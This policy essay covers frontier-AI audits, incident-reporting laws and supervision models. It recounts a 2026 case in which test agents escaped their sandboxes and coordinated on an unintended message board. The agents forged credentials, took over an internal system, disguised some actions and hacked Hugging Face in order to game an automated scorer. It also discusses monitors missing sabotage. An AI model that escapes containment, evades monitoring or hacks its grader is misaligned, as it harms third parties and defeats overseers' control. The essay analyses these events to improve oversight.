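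The November revision of the FRONTIER Act comes closer to the Gujarat model, because the government could assign evaluators to a developer. An evaluator who does not depend on the developer for the next job has much less reason to please it. The July version already provided for annual audits and licensed verification organisations with conflict-of-interest rules, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises bills.

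Letting officials assign auditors creates a different danger, since they could send a hostile auditor to a company they dislike and a lenient one to an ally. After the government's treatment of Anthropic in June, developers have reason to worry about this. A random draw from a list of accredited auditors would protect against both, if the list is long enough and leaves out anyone with a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB to supervise auditors, with standard contract terms so that companies can't shop for a favourable auditor. They also want research into payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

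### What the auditor may see

An Illinois developer must give its auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the Act requires it to publish. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The Act doesn't specify whether "materials" include a working copy of the model or the computing power to test it. A developer could argue that documents are enough for a compliance audit, so an auditor who wanted to repeat a dangerous-capability test might have to negotiate for access.

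Documents can mislead an auditor who doesn't check them at the source. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, when €1.9 billion that it claimed to hold in Asian banks turned out not to exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved the accounts for years. The *Financial Times* reported that for several years EY had relied on documents from Wirecard and an outside trustee instead of asking a bank in Singapore directly. An auditor of an AI company makes a similar mistake by accepting the company's summary of its monitoring alerts without drawing its own sample from the logs.

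Brundage and colleagues use four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how far an auditor has gone beyond the company's word:

- **Level 1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system.
- **Level 2** gives auditors more non-public information, so that they depend less on the company's statements and can assess the risks of the company as a whole.
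- **Level 3** requires them to take still less for granted across the company's systems and practices.
- **Level 4** allows them to rule out deception by the company that would materially change the findings.

The paper recommends the first level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It says the top two are not yet technically and organisationally feasible. Printing the level on each report would be useful, because readers could otherwise mistake a review of documents for an investigation that looked for fraud. The Illinois report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information examined, but it does not have to state a level.

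More access isn't always the best way to improve an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) simulated three audit tasks, training a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job in each. They varied how much of the target model the probe could access, how many queries or responses it could use, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times.

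At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. Higher levels added numerical scores for how strongly the model favoured the answer, then one or more hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. For the second and third tasks, the researchers measured how well the probe distinguished dishonest responses from honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

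| Task | Target models | Benefit of more access | Benefit of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error fell by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error fell by 0.04 to 0.10 with the larger probes |
| Detect a developer that passes off the model's response to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Average score rose from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Gains up to about 100 queries per model, then little |
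| Detect lies by a language model | Four large language models | One hidden layer added 0.13 on average; deeper layers added little | Going from 100 to 3,000 responses added 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them |

The first result follows from what the auditor is measuring. A fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the answer and the difficulty is getting enough of them. If a tool selects about half of each group and the auditor submits *n* cases, split equally between the groups, the standard error of the estimated gap is about

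*1/√n*

The typical error is about ten percentage points with 100 cases and about one with 10,000. For a tool that ranks job applicants, the right to submit thousands of test applications may be more useful to an auditor than access to its code.

In the second task, the developer chose a plausible-looking substitute response. The probe could not detect the swap from yes-or-no answers alone, however many queries it made. The hidden layers helped because they carry traces of the input that produced the answer. This task is closer to what an auditor faces if a developer has something to hide, and no amount of public testing would make up for the lack of access to those layers.

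Lie detection fell between the two. With 3,000 responses but no hidden layers, the probe scored 0.90, slightly worse than with 100 responses and one hidden layer. With 3,000 responses and one layer, it scored 0.98. But researchers had instructed the models to tell these lies. On kinds of lies absent from the probe's training data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most data and full access. For one kind, more access to the model made the results worse, perhaps because the probe had learned details specific to its training examples.

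The classifiers in the first two tasks took only five inputs, so the exact figures won't carry over to a frontier model, but the pattern is still useful for drafting a law. A legislature could name the audit's purpose and require the combination of access, data and computing power that purpose needs. A company that wants to protect its model's internals could then offer more queries instead where these are a real substitute, as in a fairness audit, but not where the auditor has to detect manipulation.

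### Working inside the laboratory

Embedded evaluators, outside specialists who work within an AI company, could get the deepest access. They might read internal records, question staff and test models before release, but they could also come to depend on the company they evaluate.

Outside investigators can face restrictive terms, as they did in the investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face breach. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed beforehand. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. Under such terms, investigators can explain parts of what happened, but they can't follow an unexpected lead very far or test whether the model would repeat its behavior.

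*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, October 2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared outside evaluators embedded at their companies could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at the same time. The bar on simultaneous work is a fairly ordinary precaution, though it would reduce the number of evaluators available. Having employees watch could do more damage, because staff may not speak frankly to an evaluator in front of a colleague.

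Brundage and colleagues would set rather different conditions for auditors with deep access:

- The auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between auditing and the industry, in either direction.
- They choose their own measures and can change the scope when new problems appear.
- The company can correct factual errors but can't influence the conclusions.
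- Only some members of the team see the most sensitive material, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

The last condition addresses much of the companies' concern about leaks. OpenAI's seven fixed questions would not meet the second condition. Even under good terms, embedded evaluators who have lunch with the same engineers every day will face social pressure, so it would make sense to rotate them and have an outside team review their work.

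### What gets published

New York City's law on hiring tools shows how little a duty to publish can achieve by itself. Employers that use a tool covered by the law must post a summary of its annual bias audit and tell applicants about the tool. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices from 13.

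The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion and lets employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer that posts nothing may have no such tool, may have decided that its managers retain enough discretion, or may be ignoring the law. Applicants can't tell which of these is true, and Wright and colleagues point out that the same ambiguity makes non-compliance very hard to measure.

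The city did little to check whether companies were complying. In December 2025 the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed how the responsible department had enforced the law. The department had examined 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, but the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints but had received only two in about two years. Operators at the city's hotline misdirected 75% of the test calls made by the comptroller's staff.

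Illinois will avoid part of this problem by publishing a list of the large frontier developers that have filed disclosure statements, which anyone can compare with the published audits. A developer that skips its audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation.

The Illinois developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy. It makes the redactions itself and can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each kind of redaction as far as it safely can. State officials receive only the redacted version, even if they ask for access to the report, so they may have to judge whether a passage was a genuine trade secret without having read it. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's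 board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators. This is better because regulators can act on confidential information without making it public.

The same disagreement has arisen over voluntary reviews. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' sources said both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared findings could reveal trade secrets.

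The fear is reasonable up to a point, because details of how a company trains or protects a model could help a competitor or someone trying to get past its safeguards. But as one of Reuters' sources noted, the information companies consider most valuable can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. Suppose a monitor misses a particular kind of sabotage. The company may call the monitor's design a secret, but an evaluator can't fully explain the weakness without describing that design.

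A workable compromise would give the evaluator the final say over the published conclusion, including a statement of whether the redacted material makes the company look better or worse. To protect a design, the company could ask for specific supporting details to be removed, but it couldn't hide a finding that the design doesn't work. A regulator or other neutral body would settle disputes.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

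On 20 October 2026, METR published an outside review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR examined the section of Anthropic's risk report that supported this claim, including some material that Anthropic had withheld from the public version.

METR's best guess was that the claim was correct. It based this mainly on the models' lack of ability to cause such harm, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. If safety depends on a lack of ability, the conclusion will stop holding as the models improve, and METR's own figures show software abilities improving very quickly.

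METR was much more critical of the evidence. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if one existed. Suppose that a method would report "low risk" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. A reader who began with even odds would have only a 54% belief in low risk after seeing the result, because

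*0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 0.54*

These are invented figures, but they show how METR could agree with a conclusion while giving the company's argument for it little weight.

Examples left out of the published report led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't examine those examples, but METR was able to tell them that the examples reflect badly on the monitoring.

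METR could not prove that the models were safe and had no power to order better monitoring. An Illinois auditor might not even have to raise METR's main criticism. If Anthropic's framework promised a risk assessment and the company carried it out as described, the company could have "substantially complied" even if the assessment was poor. The auditor could still criticise the assessment when reviewing internal controls, and a good auditor probably would.

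### If the auditor is wrong

Illinois punishes a developer that fails to get an audit, but the Act has no penalty for an auditor who carries one out badly. The lead auditor must sign the report and certify the results, which might support a claim of fraud if the auditor knew they were false. The developer could sue a merely careless auditor under its contract, but it has little reason to do so if the report was better than it deserved.

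People other than the auditor's client may find it hard to sue the auditor. In *Ultramares v. Touche*, a 1931 case, New York's highest court held that a lender could not recover from accountants for negligence in an audit made for someone else, though it could sue them for fraud. The judges worried that one mistake could expose accountants to enormous claims from people they had never dealt with. Courts in many states have since become somewhat more willing to allow such claims, and American securities law gives investors further rights. A person harmed by an AI model would still have to show that better auditing would have prevented the harm.

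Germany increased the consequences for audit failures after the Wirecard accounting scandal. In 2023 its audit regulator fined EY's German firm €500,000 and banned it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, which include listed ones. The ban probably hurt the firm more than the fine. Parliament had already raised the limit on an auditor's liability for negligence at a listed company from €4 million to €16 million and removed the limit for gross negligence.

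Unlimited liability would probably be a mistake for AI auditors for now. A small non-profit could not pay for the damage from a catastrophic cyberattack, and insurers might refuse to cover it, so the threat would mostly drive careful organisations out of the market. Brundage and colleagues suggest protecting auditors who act in good faith, if they follow established best practice. Combining this protection with a licence that a regulator can revoke would punish careless work without ruining auditors for every honest mistake.

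### Whether there are enough auditors

NetChoice's main objection to the Illinois law was that it required companies to hire auditors who don't exist. It argued that no organisation certifies such auditors and that there is no recognised method for auditing a frontier model. It asked legislators to remove the requirement or first study whether the necessary experts and standards could be ready. It also objected to a ban on models that posed an "unreasonable" catastrophic risk. The final law does not include that ban, so auditors won't have to decide what "unreasonable" means.

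The number of audits should be manageable at first, because only a handful of companies currently exceed both the computing and the revenue thresholds. An experienced compliance auditor can do much of the work, such as checking whether a developer published the right documents, ran the tests it promised and gave its safety staff the authority described in its framework. Few people can judge whether a dangerous-capability test was any good. Many of them have worked for the leading developers, hold their shares or may want a job there, so the rules on independence leave even fewer who are eligible.

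Demand for auditors is growing faster than the Illinois statute alone would suggest, because the White House accord requires six companies to hire them by the end of December 2026, a year before the Illinois requirement begins. The companies will compete with each other and with government institutes for some of the same people. If a company hires a weak auditor because nobody better is available, the public may trust the company more than it deserves.

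Waiting for a mature profession would slow its development, since few firms will train AI auditors without paying clients. In 2003 the PCAOB, the American audit regulator, adopted the accounting profession's existing standards as a temporary measure and replaced them over time. AI auditing has far fewer existing standards to draw on, so it would be sensible to start with what auditors can already do and add harder tasks as methods improve. Brundage and colleagues suggest that organisations form consortia or subcontract specialists, which would let a compliance firm work with a team that knows how to test models. The July FRONTIER bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, monitor whether the market has enough auditors.

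It is harder for the government to assign auditors while the market is small. A random draw among three organisations gives little protection if two of them have recently worked for the developer. Central payment and repeat checks need fewer auditors, so Illinois could adopt them first. The state already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of administering the Act, and the legislature could expand it to pay for audits and for a second team to recheck part of each audit.

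## Reporting and investigating incidents

An annual audit may come months after an accident, so several AI laws also require developers to report serious incidents within days. Someone first has to notice the event and recognise that it fits the law's definition, which starts the deadline for telling a public body. Investigators then need to find out why it happened and publish their findings, so that companies and lawmakers can change the practices or rules that contributed to it. If an event falls outside the definition, officials may never hear of it, and another company may repeat the mistake.

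### What companies have to report

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
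- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

California and Illinois both set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Deception is therefore the only one of California's four incident categories that can require a report before anyone has suffered serious harm. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the law passed by the Illinois General Assembly use the same categories but set shorter deadlines.

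The EU's AI Act has separate reporting systems for high-risk AI, such as hiring software, and for general-purpose models with systemic risk, according to draft guidance from the European Commission (2025). The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights. An incident can qualify even if it has only one victim. The Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, according to BCLP's *The EU’s General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

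| Law | First report due | Recipient | Near misses | Internal use and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | Only some deception by a model | Covered, except deception in a test designed to elicit it |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California | As in California |
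| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours after the developer has facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred | Emergency management agency and attorney general | As in California | As in California |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities | Not covered | In-house use and real-world trials, but not laboratory tests |
| EU AI Act, systemic-risk models (under the Code) | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office | Not covered | Doubtful if the model is not on the market |

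All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the first report can be very brief. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use. The developer may add to this later but doesn't have to. Officials have a much better chance of learning something under the European Code, which, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), requires a company to analyse the root cause, send updates every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

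### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The tests ran in environments meant to be isolated from the internet, with some safeguards switched off. Agents running on the models escaped these environments, found login credentials left exposed online, and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report. An unreleased research model did most of this, alongside GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

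*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had shared a message board that OpenAI never intended to exist, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had test problems that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it.

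OpenAI had several earlier chances to intervene. Agents in training had begun leaving each other messages in May. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff discovered that agents had taken control of a shared internal system. OpenAI closed the holes it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not realised that the agents were communicating.

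Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity. OpenAI linked the two on 20 July and disclosed the connection publicly the next day. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI's monitoring had failed to alert the researchers running the test. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

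### How the same facts fare under each law

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The official was clearly right about three of the four categories, since nobody has reported an injury or anything close to $1 billion in damage.

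The deception category is less clear. Goyal and colleagues describe the law as covering behaviour outside an evaluation, but the text exempts only an evaluation designed to elicit deception of the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The agents used a forged credential to take over an internal system, and they disguised some of their actions in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues reviewed. But the disguises were small experiments, and the agents' recorded reasoning was about fooling an automated scorer, not people. Lawyers could argue at length about whether this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI could probably defend a decision not to report, which is a poor result because the law is meant to ensure that officials learn about a loss of control.

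The result would be the same in New York and Illinois once their laws take effect in January 2027, because both copied the definition. New York's original text was broader. According to Mondaq's *New York’s RAISE Act*, it covered events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request. It also covered critical failures of technical controls, according to the National Law Review. OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the breach fell outside that text. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would also have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

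The EU comes closest to requiring a report. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Counting from 20 July, its deadline would have been 25 July. But the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the unreleased model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, so OpenAI might argue that the exemption covers the whole event. The Commission reportedly plans to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, which may settle whether the exemption applies.

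OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July came sooner than any of these laws would have required, counting from the day it made the connection. A report on the takeover that staff found on 5 July would have been more useful. If the law had covered that takeover, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report to officials by 8 July, three days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

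In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Singer and colleagues, in the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, also want the state to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. A sensible amendment would require a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission or defeats the controls meant to contain it, even if no one is hurt.

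### What the outside researchers could investigate

Only one outside investigation has published its findings so far, and no public body chose its questions. OpenAI agreed the seven questions with Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, and Greenblatt, from the research organisation Redwood Research. The questions covered which models were involved, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, and whether they hid their actions or worked together. OpenAI added a question about whether the test itself encouraged the behaviour.

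The researchers had a good deal of access within those limits. OpenAI had planned to host them for two days but invited them back twice, for six days in total, after the first data proved incomplete. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI said were unredacted. They traced a random sample of messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated from this that they had slightly more than 90% of the agents' message-board activity from 7 to 13 July. They took no payment from OpenAI.

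There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. They found that it often adopted the perspective of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

OpenAI used its right to redact some details of how it had trained and used the unreleased model. The researchers were still able to state that, apart from the redactions they marked, nothing important to their conclusions was missing, which is a useful safeguard. The limits on scope probably mattered more than the redactions. The agreed period, 26 June to 13 July, left out the warnings in May and the agents' later activity against OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreed scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach and the quality of the company's response.

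The two accounts agree on the main dates, the models and the agents' motive. But the researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking it was outside their remit. The public has to rely largely on OpenAI for what staff knew in May and why they let testing continue in June. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation, which could examine those decisions.

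### How aviation investigates accidents

In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents, and airlines can't decide which questions it may ask. The board is separate from the FAA and has been independent of the Transportation Department since 1975. Aircraft operators must notify it immediately of accidents and of certain serious incidents, such as a flight-control failure, even if everyone lands safely. It can subpoena evidence, and it publishes its findings. It can't change the rules itself, but the Transportation Department must respond to its recommendations within 90 days.

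This separation lets the board criticise the regulator. In September 2019, after the two 737 MAX crashes, it told the FAA to re-examine the assumptions about pilots' reactions used in the aircraft's safety assessment. A regulator investigating its own approval might have been slower to question those assumptions.

Aviation also has a confidential system for reporting near misses, which grew out of a crash that a warning might have prevented. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles Airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

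Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes the names and circulates the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the person reports it within ten days, unless it involved a crime or an accident. OpenAI's discoveries in June and early July were similar warnings. Other laboratories could have learned through a confidential reporting system that agents were using shared software tools to communicate and escape.

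AI reports would be harder to keep anonymous because there are so few frontier developers. The three states keep incident reports out of public records and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Readers may still guess the company from a summary of one unusual incident, but engineers elsewhere will learn little from a summary vague enough to prevent this. A technical account shared confidentially among laboratories could be more detailed.

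The NTSB does not assign blame, and federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. People are more willing to admit a mistake when the report can't be used against them in court, and investigators can concentrate on why the mistake was easy to make. However, the process puts victims' families at a disadvantage. The board lets manufacturers and airlines contribute technical experts to an investigation but excludes the families' lawyers. Families can use the investigators' factual findings in court, but they can't rely on the board's conclusion about the cause and may have to pay experts to establish it again. They also often wait more than a year for the final report.

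An AI investigation board could reduce this drawback by protecting only its analysis and what staff tell its investigators. Logs, test results and internal messages would remain available to courts and prosecutors. The board should also be able to order a company to preserve these records, since AI agents or routine deletion may destroy them before anyone sues.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only people who know about an incident that harms nobody outside the company. SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and inform directors each quarter.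 If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

Winshell (2025) says in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of employees SB 53 protects. An engineer who builds training software and sees agents exchanging messages may not be covered. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* points out that older Californian law protects all employees who report a violation of law. But SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report those messages, so the engineer might struggle to identify a violation. Even an employee SB 53 covers would need reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the act or that a catastrophic risk posed a specific and substantial danger. Neither law clearly protects someone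 who goes to a journalist.

New York removed the whistleblower section from the RAISE Act when it amended the law, but the state's general employment law still protects current and former employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if no law was broken. Illinois uses California's definition of a covered employee but adds stronger duties on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

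The EU protects a wider group. Since August 2026 its whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act, and it covers employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff. They can report internally or go straight to the authorities, and the AI Office has run an encrypted channel for anonymous tips since November 2025. They can also go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. Whistleblowers must still reasonably believe that someone has broken EU law or is likely to. Most staff at the leading Western developers also work in the United States, and it is unclear how much the directive would help an engineer in San Francisco whose American employer dismissed her for contacting EU authorities.

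### Companies that would rather not know

Even a strict reporting deadline has no effect if the company never discovers the incident. Critics argue that reporting duties can make companies less likely to discover incidents, because a developer that monitors its agents closely will find more to report than a rival that keeps few logs and can honestly say it found nothing. Each report may bring bad press, lawsuits and an investigation.

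One proposal would start the deadline when a company knew or should have known about an incident. American health-privacy law already does this for stolen patient records, treating a breach as discovered on the day the company would have found it with reasonable diligence. For OpenAI, such a rule would have focused attention on the alert of 27 June and the takeover that staff found on 5 July. The company would have had to show that its response was reasonable given what it knew then.

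One weakness of the standard is that warnings look clearer after a disaster. A large laboratory may receive thousands of security alerts a week, and if it fears punishment for missing any of them, it may forward them all to an agency that can't read that many. A regulator could limit these problems by publishing minimum requirements for monitoring, such as which logs to keep and which alerts a senior person must review. A company that met them would normally have shown reasonable diligence.

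The penalty for failing to report also has to be large enough to deter companies. SB 53 caps it at $1 million per violation and applies it only to large developers, although smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report. If a company expects a report to cost it $20 million in lost business and legal fees, the fine would not change its decision to stay silent, even if the company were certain to be caught.

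Lawmakers can reduce the legal risk of reporting an incident as well as increase the penalties for failing to report one. The European Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but the firm doubts whether this will hold in practice. A clearer rule would reduce the penalty for a mistake if the company reported it promptly, and increase the penalty if an outsider or a whistleblower revealed the mistake first.

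The European Code also directly requires signatories to check the news, research papers and incident databases for signs that their models were involved in an incident, and to give users and other outsiders a way to report one. A company that took this duty seriously would have compared Hugging Face's announcement of 16 July with its own records that day.

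## Continuous supervision: models from financial regulation

An incident report reaches officials only if a company notices the event and decides the law covers it. Bank regulators depend much less on companies coming forward, because they supervise banks continuously and can demand information or changes before anything has gone wrong.

### How officials supervise a bank

A company needs a licence before it may take deposits. The regulator examines its business plan, its starting capital and the record of the people who will own and run it, and can later withdraw the licence. The equivalent for AI would be to license the developer rather than approve each model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested this to a US Senate committee in May 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included it in an outline for a bill that September. Congress has not enacted it. Registration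 in Illinois will not involve judging whether a company is fit to build frontier models.

Banks must hold capital to absorb losses. A bank with $100 billion of loans, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of shareholders' capital can lose $10 billion before its depositors are at risk. International rules require capital of at least 4.5% of a bank's risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%. The worst losses from an AI model would fall on people outside the company that developed it. Requiring the developer to hold more capital would not stop a cyberattack, but it would leave more assets to pay victims and give the developer more to lose from carelessness. Compulsory insurance could have a similar effect. In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. An official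 could check a company's accounts to see whether it had spent the money, but not whether the research was any good.

**Resident examiners.** At the largest American banks, government examiners work on site all year. They read internal reports, question managers and follow a problem until the bank fixes it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes the closest proposals for AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants outside teams to have "employee-like access", and OpenAI backs the FRONTIER Act's plan for embedded evaluators. A bank examiner, however, works for an agency that can order the bank to act on the examiner's findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can't change how companies behave without other tools, such as a duty for companies to fix what the testers find. The SAFE AI Act is closer to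 the banking model because its evaluators would work for the government.

**Stress tests.** The Federal Reserve writes a scenario for a severe recession and calculates what each large bank would lose. In 2024, unemployment in the scenario rose to 10% and house prices fell by 36%. The 31 banks would together have lost about $685 billion, and their combined capital ratio would have fallen from 12.7% to 9.9%. The result then determines how much capital each bank must hold. Leaving aside dividends and a surcharge on the biggest banks,

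*required ratio = 4.5% + the larger of 2.5% and the fall in the test*

A bank whose capital ratio fell from 12% to 8% in the stress test would need a ratio of 8.5%. An AI regulator could give every developer the same simulated emergency, such as a thousand agents escaping from a test environment on a Saturday night, and measure how long the company took to notice, stop them and warn the victims. A slow company would have to run fewer agents until it improved. Stress testing is probably the least developed of the AI equivalents to financial supervision. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked British regulators to run AI stress tests, but for banks and insurers that use AI rather than for AI developers.

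**Rules for the bank's own models.** Banks estimate their risks with statistical models and have an incentive to prefer models that understate those risks. American guidance from 2011 asked banks to list their models, compare predictions with results, and have people who did not build a model test it. The testers needed enough skill and authority to force changes. For an AI developer, the equivalents of these models are the evaluations and monitors that support its safety claims. The internal teams in the White House accord would do part of this testing. In 2023 the legal scholar Jonas Schuett proposed a fuller version, the "three lines of defence" that banks use. Engineers manage the risk, separate risk staff challenge them, and internal auditors check both groups and report to the board.

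**Confidential findings.** Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 and send its managers a list of problems to fix. The bank may not publish either, partly because a bad rating could cause depositors to panic. Similarly, signatories to the EU's Code of Practice send the Commission safety reports that the public does not see in full. But customers cannot start a run on an AI company, so the case for secrecy is weaker. The remaining reasons are mostly to protect trade secrets and to hide weaknesses that an attacker could use. A supervisor could publish many findings once the company had fixed the problems.

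**Escalation.** If a bank does not fix a problem, the supervisor can move to a private written agreement, a public order, a fine, the removal of managers and finally closure. A 1991 law requires regulators to restrict a bank's growth when its capital falls below a set level, and normally to close it within 90 days once its capital is 2% of its assets or less. AI developers' safety frameworks also attach consequences to thresholds, but the developers choose both.

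### Supervisors who saw problems and waited

Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, collapsed in September 2008 after years of reckless mortgage lending. A Senate investigation found that its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies over about five years without forcing the bank to correct its lending. The office got its funding from fees on the lenders it supervised. Washington Mutual provided 12% to 15% of the office's revenue and could have moved to another regulator. Congress voted to abolish the office in 2010.

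The biggest American investment banks had a lighter arrangement, under which they volunteered from 2004 for supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main regulator of US financial markets. By September 2008, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt, and Bear Stearns and Merrill Lynch had agreed to sell themselves to avoid bankruptcy. The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, ended the programme and concluded that "voluntary regulation does not work".

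Fifteen years later, compulsory supervision failed too. Silicon Valley Bank had tripled in size in two years and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

The Federal Reserve published a review of its own conduct seven weeks later. In November 2021 its examiners had found serious weaknesses in the bank's preparations for a shortage of cash, but still rated its liquidity satisfactory. The following summer they lowered its rating for management and started work on a private agreement, which they had not finished when the bank failed. By then the bank had 31 unresolved findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The Fed concluded that its supervisors had spent too long collecting evidence and seeking consensus. It also blamed looser rules for banks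 of this size and a policy shift that made supervisors less assertive.

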